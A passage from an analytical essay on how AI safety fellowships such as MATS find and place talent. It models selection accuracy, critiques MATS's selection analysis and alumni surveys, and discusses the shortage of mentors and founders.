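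Individual gaps also vary widely around the average. With an exponential tail, the best of the 2,200 applicants exceeds the best rejected person by about 5.4m, while the last person admitted exceeds that person by only m/120. If the last fellow admitted had never applied, it would have made little difference to the programme.

This helps to explain why employers disagree about how replaceable people are. 80,000 Hours simulated hiring rounds in a spreadsheet. With a bell curve, the gap between the two best candidates shrank as more people applied and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations. With a log-normal distribution, it grew. But for an employer filling ten posts at once, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh candidates, and that was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson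 and colleagues, 2016) proves the general pattern for the top two. As the number of draws grows, the expected gap shrinks for a bell curve, stays constant for an exponential, and widens for log-normal distributions and power laws. The log-normal gap widens slowly, however, and in the 80,000 Hours simulations it stayed flat when the spread parameter was 0.4. The physicists' citations imply a spread of about 0.87, which is enough for the gap to widen.

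People who hire for a single post report large gaps between their first and second choices. A 2024 survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run effective altruist organisations, asked how much money would make respondents indifferent between the two in a typical hiring round. The median answers were $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. *I found this finding in the MCF 2024 survey interesting*, a forum post about the result, advises people with a job offer not to assume that the runner-up would do as well. In another discussion, *If you lose your top choice due to insufficient salary*, a recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism could not recall a round in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable. The recruiter guessed that the best candidate might have twice the impact of the next, and said that the centre sometimes leaves a post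 empty because the gap is so large.

These are impressions formed during selection, and employers never see how the runner-up would have done in the job. They also describe rounds with one vacancy, so they are weak evidence about a fellowship with 120 seats, where the choice between candidates for the last seat is close to random because they are almost equally good.

80,000 Hours notes that taking a job frees the runner-up for another one. If the runner-up does useful work there, the field gains more than the difference between how well the two would have done the first job.

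### More seats from the same pool

If employers create a 121st job without attracting more applicants, perfect selectors give it to the next-best applicant, who in the exponential example is 2.9 times as good as the average one. The field would gain about as much from 53 more applicants for the existing 120 jobs. Doubling the jobs to 240 raises total output by 65%, while doubling the applicants raises it by 18%. However, the second 120 people hired average 2.5m, compared with 3.9m for the first 120. Quality also declines over time when a programme admits cohort after cohort from a pool that new applicants don't replenish fast enough, because the early cohorts take the best people.

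Extra applicants add more relative to extra jobs as the tail gets heavier. With a tail like the one in physicists' citations, doubling the jobs still adds more than doubling the applicants, 55% against 26%. With a = 2, each adds 41%. In the 80/20 case, doubling the jobs adds only 10% and doubling the applicants adds 82%, because most of the value lies in the few people at the very top, who would be hired even without the extra jobs. A job costs far more than an application, so we cannot tell from these figures alone where the next dollar should go, but we can conclude that a shortage of applicants is not the main limit on output unless the tail is very heavy.

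Training more people than employers will hire helps the search for exceptional researchers only if selectors make mistakes. Suppose employers will hire 120 people and a fellowship trains 240. If selectors ranked the applicants correctly, the 120 best would get the jobs even if the fellowship trained only 120. But if they ranked the eventual best researcher 150th, only the larger fellowship would admit that person.

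## Whether exceptional people can be recognised early

The discussion of gains from a larger pool assumed that selectors pick the best applicants without error. In practice, selectors rely on a score. The score's screening accuracy is its correlation with later performance, from 0 (no better than choosing at random) to 1 (a perfect ranking). The fullest evidence on screening accuracy in AI safety is the analysis of how MATS chose its fellows, which covers cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, the last of them in summer 2026.

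### Where the MATS analysis comes from

The analysis has 31 numbered parts and no named author. It sits on a general-purpose web host instead of MATS's own site, and MATS does not appear to have announced it. MATS very likely produced it, though, since it uses MATS's application records, mentors' ratings and alumni survey. Its part *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* cites a colleague's memo on how to filter fellows. The process it describes also resembles the one in MATS's public instructions for a later 2026 round, where applicants fill in a general form, go through central evaluations and then apply to particular research groups.

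A language model probably did much of the work for MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* The document records a software bug that silently emptied several columns of data before the analysis began, and the overview mentions a note "saved to project memory". The commentary contradicts the tables beside it in several places. The tables deserve more trust, though nobody outside MATS can check them.

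### What the composite score predicts

In summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. A language model gave applicants in empirical research a composite score from 0 to 4, weighted 50% on research skill, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compared applicants' composite scores with whether at least one research group ranked them. The groups ranked 147 of the 1,683 empirical applicants. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of this is circular, because most applicants with low scores never reached a group. Among the 791 who did, the figure was 68%.

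Even the 68% figure measures only agreement between two forecasts. The groups were also predicting performance, partly from the same materials, and no mentor had yet rated the fellows' work in the summer programme.

The commentary overstates how well the score predicts which applicants groups list. It says that groups listed 60–70% of the top tenth of scorers, but the table gives 29% for the top fifth, so the top tenth cannot exceed 58%. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* likewise recommends rejecting everyone in the bottom 30–40% of those who reach the last stage, saying that almost none of them have a chance. But in its own table, groups listed 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of applicants in the lowest four tenths. Those four tenths included 33 of the 130 listed people in the sample, so rejecting them would have removed a quarter of the applicants whom mentors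 wanted.

### The coding test

MATS gave applicants to cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 the same CodeSignal coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that successful applicants had outscored unsuccessful ones in 70–78% of comparisons. Among the fellows, however, test scores did not predict mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, which average about −0.09 over all 198 fellows. Given the sampling error, a true correlation above 0.05 is unlikely. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

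The applicant yeedrag (2025) describes a similar pattern in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. They put the average MATS applicant's score at 540 out of 600 and knew people who got in with 500 or 480, but they received no offer themselves despite a perfect score.

The coding test may still be useful despite the null result. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and someone who gets in with a poor coding score usually has another strength to compensate. Suppose coding and some unrelated strength count equally for admission, and MATS takes the top tenth on the total. If coding matters about 70% as much as the other strength for research, coding scores will have zero correlation with performance among the fellows, even though they help predict performance across the whole applicant pool. The null result is good evidence that the test had too much weight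 in admissions, but much weaker evidence that it should have none.

The same caution applies to a comparison with an external work test. One of the research groups, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, sends selected applicants a five-hour engineering task. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite score and the task result among the 87 people who finished it. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26, and all 87 had already passed several stages of selection, which narrows the differences between them.

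Tests like these may also become less useful as AI models improve. Tristan Hume leads a performance engineering team at Anthropic that has given a take-home task to more than 1,000 candidates since early 2024. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume explains that he has had to redesign the task because one that separates strong from weak candidates today may be trivial for next year's models.

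### How much an application reveals

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicted mentors' ratings from everything on file, including coding scores, education and, from cohort 8.0, reviewers' marks for research independence and publications. These data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, equivalent to correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. The commentary summarises this as less than 25%, which is wrong for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0.

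These figures are probably too high in one respect. MATS had complete data on only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort and apparently used five inputs for the first cohort and nine for the other two. In samples that small, five columns of random numbers would "explain" 9% of the variation and nine would explain about 14–17%, so the result for cohort 7.0 is no better than chance. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives even smaller samples for the first two cohorts, 37 and 58, which would make this inflation worse.

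Correlations measured among admitted fellows are too low in another respect, because fellows resemble one another more than applicants do. If MATS had simply taken the 120 highest scores out of 2,200, a score that correlated 0.5 with performance across all applicants would correlate only 0.21 among those admitted. MATS does not select so mechanically, so the understatement is smaller. For the application as a whole, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6 seems a fair guess, though it rests on mentors' ratings rather than fellows' later achievements.

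Human reviewers predicted fellows' ratings better than the simplest automated method did. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* had a language model sort the skills on earlier fellows' CVs by level of expertise and counted the entries at each level. The counts explained 5–6% of the variation in ratings, barely more than random numbers would, while reviewers' marks explained 16–18%. The summer 2026 system built much richer scores on top of such counts, so this comparison is not a fair test of it.

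MATS thinks an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth is largely guesswork. This is a problem for a search for exceptional people, which has to distinguish the very best applicants from the merely strong.

### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four scores rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 60–69% of their variation, and attributed this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every score.

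Fellows also write a research plan, which other reviewers grade. If the grade and the rating reflected the same ability, they should agree. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between them of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and almost no relation between the grades and later publications. Perhaps planning and carrying out research are different skills. If they are not, either the grade or the rating, or both, must be a very poor measure of a fellow's ability, even after weeks of work in the programme.

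It is also unclear whether changing the selection process improved ratings. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 and calls them remarkably stable. They are roughly stable, but cohort 9.0, the first for which MATS added some central review, had the highest average, and the share of fellows rated 8 or more rose from 25% to 40%. With about 100 fellows in each cohort, chance would seldom produce a rise that large. Mentors may have become more generous, or the mix of mentors may have changed, so the rise does not prove that central review worked, but it weakens the claim that selection methods make no visible difference.

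A rating after three months is only an indirect measure of impact. In 2023, MATS staff thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows in a cohort accounted for most of its impact, but said it is hard to judge a fellow's research and career until 3–12 months after the programme.

### Putting errors into the arithmetic

Selection errors reduce the gain from a larger pool much more than they reduce the quality of the people chosen. Suppose research quality is log-normal, and let s be the standard deviation of its logarithm. Selectors see only a normally distributed score whose correlation with the logarithm of quality is r. They admit everyone whose score is more than t standard deviations above average.

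The share of applicants they admit is Φ(−t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. To find the share of the pool's total quality that these people hold, count each applicant in proportion to their quality. This shifts the bell curve of scores to the right by s × r, so the share of quality above the cut-off is Φ(sr − t). Dividing the share of quality by the share of people gives

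average quality of those chosen = pool average × Φ(sr − t) / Φ(−t).

If r is 0, the fraction equals 1 and the people chosen are no better than the pool. In the table, s is 1, which makes the pool slightly more unequal than the physicists' citations. Quality is given in multiples of the pool's average.

| Screening accuracy (r) | 120 chosen from 2,200 | 120 chosen from 4,400 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
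| 1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 9% |

Doubling the pool at an accuracy of 0.5 adds 0.36 times the pool's average per seat, less than a quarter of the gain under perfect selection. At an accuracy of 0.3, it adds a tenth of the average. Raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 with the original 2,200 applicants would improve the cohort slightly more than doubling the pool.

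Applicants who are lucky on the day also take seats from better ones. A selector with an accuracy of 0.5 admits about eight of the best 22 people among 2,200 applicants. With 4,400 applicants, 44 people meet that standard, but the selector admits only 11 of them. The best person in the original pool had a 56% chance of a seat, which the extra applicants reduce to about 41%.

### Why errors can justify extra seats

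With errors like these, training more people than employers will hire can be worthwhile. At an accuracy of 0.5, doubling the training places from 120 to 240 would admit 12 of the best 22 applicants instead of eight.

The benefit of the extra seats depends on what mentors learn during the programme. Suppose employers hire the best 120 of the 240, judging by the application and the programme together. If this raises accuracy to 0.8, the people hired average 3.2 times the pool average, compared with 2.5 if MATS had picked 120 on their applications alone. An accuracy of 0.6 would give 2.8, the same as doubling the number of applicants. If the programme reveals nothing new, the extra seats add nothing. The poor agreement between mentors' ratings and research-plan grades is a reason to doubt that accuracy would reach 0.8.

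Edward Lazear's *Hiring Risky Workers* (1995) explains why employers in ordinary labour markets might prefer the less predictable of two candidates. Suppose one candidate will certainly produce 10 units a year, while the other is equally likely to produce 20 or nothing. Both have an expected output of 10 in the first year. After that, the employer keeps the risky candidate if they turn out well and otherwise replaces them with the safe one, so expected output rises to 15 a year. The advantage disappears if the employer cannot dismiss a risky hire who does badly, or if a rival hires away one who does well.

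*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) models a labour market in which a worker's talent shows only on the job, where every employer can see it and rivals can hire the stars away. Novices cannot pay for their own trial or promise to stay with the employer who gave them one, so employers try too few of them and bid too much for people with a track record. According to Terviö, mediocre incumbents then keep jobs that would be better used to try novices, whose expected talent is lower but who might turn out far better. The loss is worst where early information about talent is poor and a trial ties up a lot of other resources.

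Both conditions fit AI safety, where applications reveal little and each trial takes up a mentor's time and a computing budget. An organisation that takes a chance on an unknown researcher may lose them to a richer one. A philanthropic funder need not mind which safety team benefits, though it does lose if the researcher leaves safety work altogether. This is a good argument for grants that pay for fellowships, but a worse one for advertising them widely, because the model covers how many novices get a trial, not how many should apply. It also implies that organisations should let go of average staff more readily, which supporters of wide recruitment seldom propose.

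How much talent goes undiscovered is unsettled. In a 2026 lecture, *Superstars & Mediocrities*, the MIT economist David Autor asked students how far talent is scarce in itself and how far it is hard to find. Amanda Pallais reported a relevant experiment in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014). She hired 952 randomly chosen workers for data-entry jobs through an online marketplace and left public reviews of their work, some detailed and some brief. They later found more work than similar workers she had not hired, and detailed reviews helped more than brief ones. Pallais estimated that the benefits to the market exceeded what she had spent.

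Data entry takes hours to judge and research takes months, so her experiment is weak evidence of what a research trial is worth. But it shows that other employers can use a trustworthy public record of someone's work. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, some asked for a similar record, a standard assessment from each fellow's mentor covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Such assessments would cost little compared with extra seats and would make the existing seats more informative.

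### Four-week work trials

Some organisations that MATS interviewed wanted much shorter placements and suggested four-week trials used only to assess people for jobs. These would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, but would eliminate most of the research that fellows now produce. Only three such trials fit into a twelve-week programme, so screening more than three times as many people would also require giving each candidate less attention or running trials during more of the year.

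The formula can show how accurate a short trial would have to be to match a longer one. Suppose 2,200 people apply for 60 jobs and applications have an accuracy of 0.5. A programme could train 120 fellows for twelve weeks, and employers could hire the better half. If accuracy by then is 0.8, the people hired average 3.7 times the pool's average. If 540 people instead did a four-week trial for the same jobs, the trial would only need to raise accuracy to about 0.65 to give the same result, because it would test many more people.

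But a month-long trial may not reveal the qualities that matter most in exceptional researchers. Four weeks can show whether a person writes sound code, learns quickly and gets on with a team, but can hardly show whether they choose good problems. Other interviewees complained that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. The employers who proposed short trials wanted to know who would fit their own organisation, a more modest aim than spotting a future leader of the field.

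Short trials would also take more of candidates' time in total, with the 540 people giving up 2,160 weeks compared with 1,440 for the 120 fellows. Most of the 540 would leave without the finished project that helps people find work. People with a job or a family could find it harder to free up a month for an uncertain prospect than three months for a fellowship.

Neel Nanda's part of MATS already tests candidates in two steps. About 32 spend five weeks in an online exploration phase, and about eight of them continue to a twelve-week research phase. This keeps the numbers high at the start and leaves enough time to judge the few who remain. It works because one mentor runs both steps and sees the candidates' work directly. A programme with 100 mentors would need to find a way to give candidates as much attention.

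### Whether filters exclude unusual people

Kuhn advised looking for people who are "maybe amazing" and being wary of filters for "probably good". A weighted average like MATS's composite score leans towards "probably good" because it rewards people who are decent at everything. MATS also multiplies research skill by 0.85 if the experience comes from an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it comes from a distant one. An outstanding researcher from a distant field could lose 0.8 points this way, more than the difference in average score between people who reached the last stage (2.5) and those who did not (1.8).

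Applicants are also scored on how closely their ranking of the risks from AI matches a reference ranking. Research groups listed 15% of those in the top fifth for agreement and 4% of those in the bottom fifth. Agreement may show that someone knows the field, but scoring it may also disadvantage people who have thought hard and reached a different view. The analysis cannot separate the two.

The last stage works against this tendency, because any one group can choose a candidate without the others' agreement. MATS also lets some people past the filter. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that groups listed five of the 14 people who reached the last stage because of very high coding scores, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had qualified in the ordinary way.

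The people Nanda had already trained make a more telling comparison. Of the 23 who also went through the general process, nine passed the filter and 14 failed it. Groups listed almost the same share of each, five of those who passed (56%) and eight of those who failed (57%). Most of the eight probably got their places through Nanda's own process, where he had already seen their work, and with numbers this small the match is partly luck. The MATS commentary says the filter correctly placed these people below its bar, but this is true by definition and leaves open whether the bar was in the right place.

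Another 118 people got through because a language model had recommended them to particular groups. Groups listed 11% of them, below the 19% average for the last stage, so most ways around a filter will not work as well as a mentor's direct knowledge.

Some wrong rejections can also be corrected when people reapply. MATS found that repeat applicants do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them pass the early stages. Either they have improved or only the more promising ones try again. A programme that welcomes repeat applications loses less by wrongly rejecting someone, provided the person is able to wait.

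The best-known evidence of missed talent comes from mathematics. Agarwal and Gaulé, who linked olympiad scores to later citations, also compared contestants with the same scores from rich and poor countries. Those from low-income countries later wrote about a third fewer mathematics papers and received less than half as many citations. The olympiad had already identified these people as teenagers, so better screening would not have helped them. They needed a university place, money or a reason to stay in mathematics. This supports finding people in places where talent goes unused and offering them funded positions more than it supports increasing applications generally. MATS already accepts all nationalities and says that about half its fellows are international.

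No comparable figures exist for AI safety. Nobody rates the work of the applicants whom MATS turns away, so the number who were exceptional is unknown. Tracking the publications and jobs of the several hundred people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 without an offer would provide some evidence, but the fellowship itself helps those who get in, which would skew any comparison with fellows. A better test would be to award ten of the 120 seats by lottery among everyone at that stage. A few fellows would be slightly weaker, but after several cohorts MATS would have ratings for people whom its mentors had passed over.

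## What happens to people once they are found

The fourth premise of the search argument is that the field can use the exceptional people it finds, and that they achieve more in AI safety than they would have elsewhere. Programmes know little about the later careers of applicants they rejected, but they publish figures on the people they admitted, and employers have described what happens when those people look for work.

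### Where alumni go

In the recruitment notice for its ninth cohort, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. MATS gave nearly the same figures in its summer 2026 notice but left out the restriction to pre-2025 graduates, so readers would assume the figures cover recent fellows too.

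MATS received 123 replies to a survey from the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of them, but its write-up gives no response rate. Of those 106 respondents, 96 came from cohorts 5.0 to 8.1. MATS's separate record of publications lists 295 people whose latest cohort was in that range, which suggests that about a third replied. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results are best read as an upper limit. For example, if 80% of the third who replied worked in the field but only half of the others did, the overall share would be 60%.

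The survey's employment figures are also unreliable. According to the commentary, between 50% and 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but in the table the share is about 95%. The table also lists about 81% as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), including all 18 respondents from the latest cohort, which is hard to believe because they had barely finished the programme. MATS probably made a coding error, so these columns are best ignored.

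The publication figures are more trustworthy because MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracked papers by alumni whether or not they had answered the survey. For cohorts 5.0 to 7.1, 78% of survey respondents reported a publication since the programme, and the tracker found one for 73% of the people it covered. Respondents were therefore hardly more likely to have published than other alumni, although the tracker ran several months later and had more time to find papers. Respondents may still have been more likely than other alumni to have a job.

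An earlier cohort did less well. MATS followed up with the fellows from its spring 2024 extension, a longer stay for which mentors select fellows a second time. By December 2024, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 17% had not found employment, and one had co-founded the organisation Decode Research. Most had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. He calls this figure directional, and he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. His data include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field have less reason to do. He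 found 218 MATS fellows, roughly half of the 450 or so that MATS says it has trained. In reply to a comment, Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. People who think faster AI progress is dangerous would count at least some of them as losses.

Clay also found that 72 people, or 11%, had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 7% after MATS and 20% after ERA. This surprised him, because he had chosen programmes that should lead directly to a job. One commenter thought it reasonable that some people need six months to change careers rather than three. Even so, a second fellowship uses a seat that could have gone to someone no mentor had yet seen at work. Only 12% of Clay's alumni had done a fellowship beforehand, though, so most seats go to new people.

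### Whether they would have got there anyway

The share of alumni who stay in AI safety is weak evidence of what a programme achieves. A programme that admitted only people who already had job offers in the field would report that nearly all its alumni worked there, even though it had changed nothing.

In the summer of 2023, 17 of the 60 MATS fellows answered an optional question about what they would have done without the program. Nine said they would have spent the summer "somewhat less usefully" and eight "much less usefully". Their likely alternatives included working at a technology company, studying independently and doing research without a mentor. Thirteen of the 60 said they would probably have done mentored research somewhere else. These answers cover only one summer, and a person who loses a useful summer may still reach the same job a year later.

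The 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Skills came first with 32 of the 126 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. MATS comments that connections and a stronger CV dominate the answers and that skills come up less often. This is right only if the last three categories are added together, for 75 mentions. If the programme mostly helps people in those three ways, some of its effect is to decide which of several similar candidates gets a job, which benefits the field less than making fellows better researchers.

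The organisations that alumni have founded look like better evidence of exceptional people. MATS's examples include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says in the summer 2026 notice that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". As a founder he is well placed to judge this, but he is also a MATS mentor speaking in an advertisement, and people tend to overrate how much the events in their lives mattered. About Timaeus, the notice shows only that a MATS alumnus helped to found it.

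Better evidence would show whether the founders already had the plan before the programme, whether they met their co-founders or first funder there, and whether they had turned down another route to the same result. Somebody else might also have started a similar organisation without MATS. MATS has not published such an analysis for any of the start-ups it lists.

Several programmes can truthfully claim the same success. Ryan Kidd of MATS writes in his 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders* that without a workshop Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow. If so, Apollo may have needed both the workshop and MATS, and a funder who gave each full credit for Apollo would count it twice.

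Apollo is also weak evidence for needing a very large pool. Hobbhahn was already giving a guest seminar at MATS in the summer of 2023, when 461 people applied, so he must have attended before then. Kidd gives an acceptance rate of 33% for MATS's first open round, in summer 2022. MATS therefore found its best-known founder in a much smaller pool than that of 2026, when about 2,200 people applied. Larger pools may still have produced someone comparable, since organisations founded by recent fellows have had little time to grow.

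Kidd counts about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. He knows of only two start-ups from the field of one harmful kind, those that sell training environments and data to AI developers. One commenter objected that the field's central founders started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, whose work the commenter considers a main source of the danger. If that is right, the harm from two or three companies could outweigh the good done by the other 150 organisations, and the number of organisations founded is weak evidence of whether the search did any good.

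### Waiting for a supervisor

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that AI safety organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money hire very selectively. They look for people who can work alone from the start and set their own research agenda. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but could not get permission to add staff. These are impressions from a small sample, mostly about technical research, and MATS has an interest in showing that the field needs better-trained candidates.

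A shortage of supervisors does little harm to a search that finds people whom employers recognise as exceptional, but it can waste most of the value of a search that finds people whose promise is hard to see. Suppose the field can supervise 100 newcomers a year and already has 150 candidates who are good enough. If a programme then finds someone employers recognise as exceptional, that person takes the place of the weakest of the 100, and the field gains the difference between them, which may be large. If employers cannot tell the newcomer from the other candidates, the newcomer's chance of a place is only about two in three, and with 400 candidates it falls to one in four.

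Employers' way of choosing candidates makes it harder for outsiders to stand out. The interviewees said that the most persuasive evidence is having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. General academic references count for little because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. In its selection analysis, MATS found that references from AI safety organisations predicted whom research groups would choose better than other types of reference did. But they predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and most of that link disappeared once the analysis included other information. Some of their influence may therefore reflect familiarity instead of ability.

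A wider search reaches more people whom nobody in the field knows. A fellowship can give them a reference, but only if they get a seat, so advertising to another 2,000 applicants without adding seats does not produce more references. Some interviewees wanted standard mentor assessments, which might make employers rely less on personal acquaintance.

The supply of mentors is not fixed. In 2023 MATS had 15 mentors for 60 fellows and described mentors' time as its main constraint, although the same account says that lack of money limited the number of fellows. For winter 2024–25 it took 77 fellows, and added fewer mentors and fellows than it had hoped. By 2026 it had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Kidd reports that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2026 round. Many people are now willing to mentor, but those MATS considers good enough are scarce.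 The newer mentors may be less experienced or take fewer fellows each, and mentoring someone for twelve weeks is not the same as managing them for three years.

The number of seats may not be the main limit everywhere either. Weronika Zurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what is publicly known about hiring in the field, that many research fellowships leave seats unfilled, though they often accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Either few applicants meet the standard, or programmes filter too strictly. She still expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If Clay's 11% applied to them, 220 to 275 would go on to another fellowship.

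### When newcomers become mentors

The best reply to the concern about a shortage of supervisors is that exceptional people soon stop needing supervision and start supervising others, so finding them eases the shortage. How much it helps depends on how many newcomers become mentors, and how soon.

Suppose each mentor trains c newcomers a year, a fraction f of whom become mentors after d years, while a fraction a of existing mentors leave the field each year. The number of mentors in year t is then

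M(t) = (1 − a) × M(t − 1) + c × f × M(t − d).

If the number grows by a constant factor g each year, dividing through gives

g = 1 − a + c × f × g^(1 − d).

The field is growing by about 25% a year, while, according to Kidd, applications to mentor at MATS are growing by 50%. If each mentor trains two newcomers a year, 5% of mentors leave each year, and a newcomer needs three years to become a mentor, then 23% of newcomers would have to become mentors to sustain 25% growth. Sustaining 50% growth would require 62%, which seems out of reach, but 28% would be enough if newcomers needed only one year. Choosing people who can soon supervise others would therefore help the field grow more than recruiting more people who need long supervision.

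Mentoring can also be taught, to some extent. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS reports that mentors improved their mentoring abilities by 18% on average. But mentors also pass on their view of which problems matter. Another commenter on Kidd's essay argued that people overestimate such multiplier effects because recruits tend to drift from the important problem to an easier one. The commenter thought MATS had already made that mistake by replacing mentors who worked on the hard problems of alignment. Kidd sees this change as a move from theoretical to experimental work and defends it.

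People in the same discussion disagreed sharply about whether growth has lowered quality. The commenter who raised Anthropic and OpenAI said that the median MATS fellow had clearly got worse over several cohorts, and that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected this, pointing to better coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements, and to an acceptance rate that had fallen to 4.3% by summer 2025. The acceptance rate doesn't settle the question, since it would also fall if the programme attracted people who only wanted a prestigious line on their CV. Coding scores did not predict mentors' ratings of fellows, and those ratings did not rise between cohorts 6.0 and 8.0. Kidd and the commenter may also want different things from fellows, since Kidd emphasises the ability to run experiments and the commenter an understanding of the danger.

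The commenter's underlying worry was that people whom a field attracts and then rejects make its tests less informative, either by learning to imitate what selectors look for or by pressing for lower standards. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants. If the worry is justified, a larger intake makes screening less accurate, and the calculations that hold accuracy constant while the pool doubles are too optimistic.

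### Founders and other leaders

Founders can relieve the shortage faster than mentors can, because they create whole organisations. Suppose 10% of a cohort of 120 fellows become co-founders, three to an organisation, and each organisation grows to 15 people. That makes four organisations and 60 jobs, including the founders' own, or one job for every two fellows. But some of those jobs would go to senior people from outside the cohort, and the new organisations would need supervisors too.

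Kidd therefore regards founders and training programmes as primary constraints on the field's growth. He argues that researchers get more status than founders and often more pay, and that the sceptical people drawn to worrying about AI are not the type to start companies. He calls many of his claims "hot takes" and notes that he has a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself. Zurek looked for firm evidence that AI safety has too few founders and found none. She guesses that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few have much impact. She also suggests that there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

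Money is part of that support. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and grantmakers have said they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack the time to assess them. She believes that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money and that it rules out some kinds of project entirely. If a wide search found ten exceptional founders, they would need funding from these few dozen overworked grantmakers, so training one more grantmaker might do more good than finding another founder.

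Zurek also argues that programmes mostly look for researchers, although the field has more trouble filling other jobs. Experienced heads of operations, research managers and people who combine technical knowledge with political experience are scarce. General openings attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet employers' expectations. Yet a newcomer who wants a non-research job usually has to prove commitment by completing a fellowship, and most fellowships select on research ability.

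A simple calculation illustrates how much leadership ability fellowships may lose by selecting for research ability. Suppose the two abilities both follow bell curves among applicants and have a correlation of 0.3. Fellowships that take the top 5% by research ability, measured perfectly, get fellows who average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in research ability but only 0.62 in leadership ability. The leadership figure is about the 73rd percentile, so roughly a quarter of all applicants would be better leaders than the average fellow. A programme that took the top 5% by leadership ability alone could raise the leadership average to 2.06. If research ability is a large part of what makes a good leader in this field, the correlation is higher and the loss smaller.

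There are reasons to think it is higher. The head of a research group has to judge which projects deserve money, and a researcher can learn management on the job more easily than a manager can learn machine learning. The commenter who complained about declining quality thought that leaders need their own understanding of the problem more in AI safety than in ordinary business, because they get no market feedback when they are wrong. That argument applies to people who set research priorities, but it is much weaker for finance, operations or dealing with governments, where the present programmes probably overlook many capable people. In autumn 2026 MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders, which tests these abilities more directly.

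The search argument is about finding the few best researchers, but employers may not want them. According to the interviews, technical organisations mostly want "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. There is less demand for "Connectors", MATS's term for people who create new lines of research, although MATS thinks that producing more of them may benefit the field more. A brilliant Connector who cannot or will not start an organisation may have nowhere to work.

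### How long it takes, and what AI systems will do by then

People take time to become productive after they are found, and MATS's publication counts from May 2026 show how long this can take. In cohort 9.0, 12 of 87 fellows had published something after about six months. In cohort 6.0, 26 of 42 had done so after about two years. Among fellows listed under cohort 6.1, apparently those who stayed for an extension, 31 of 33 had published. Some of the difference is due to selection, because stronger fellows tend to stay on. Setting a research agenda or supervising others also takes much more experience than publishing a first paper.

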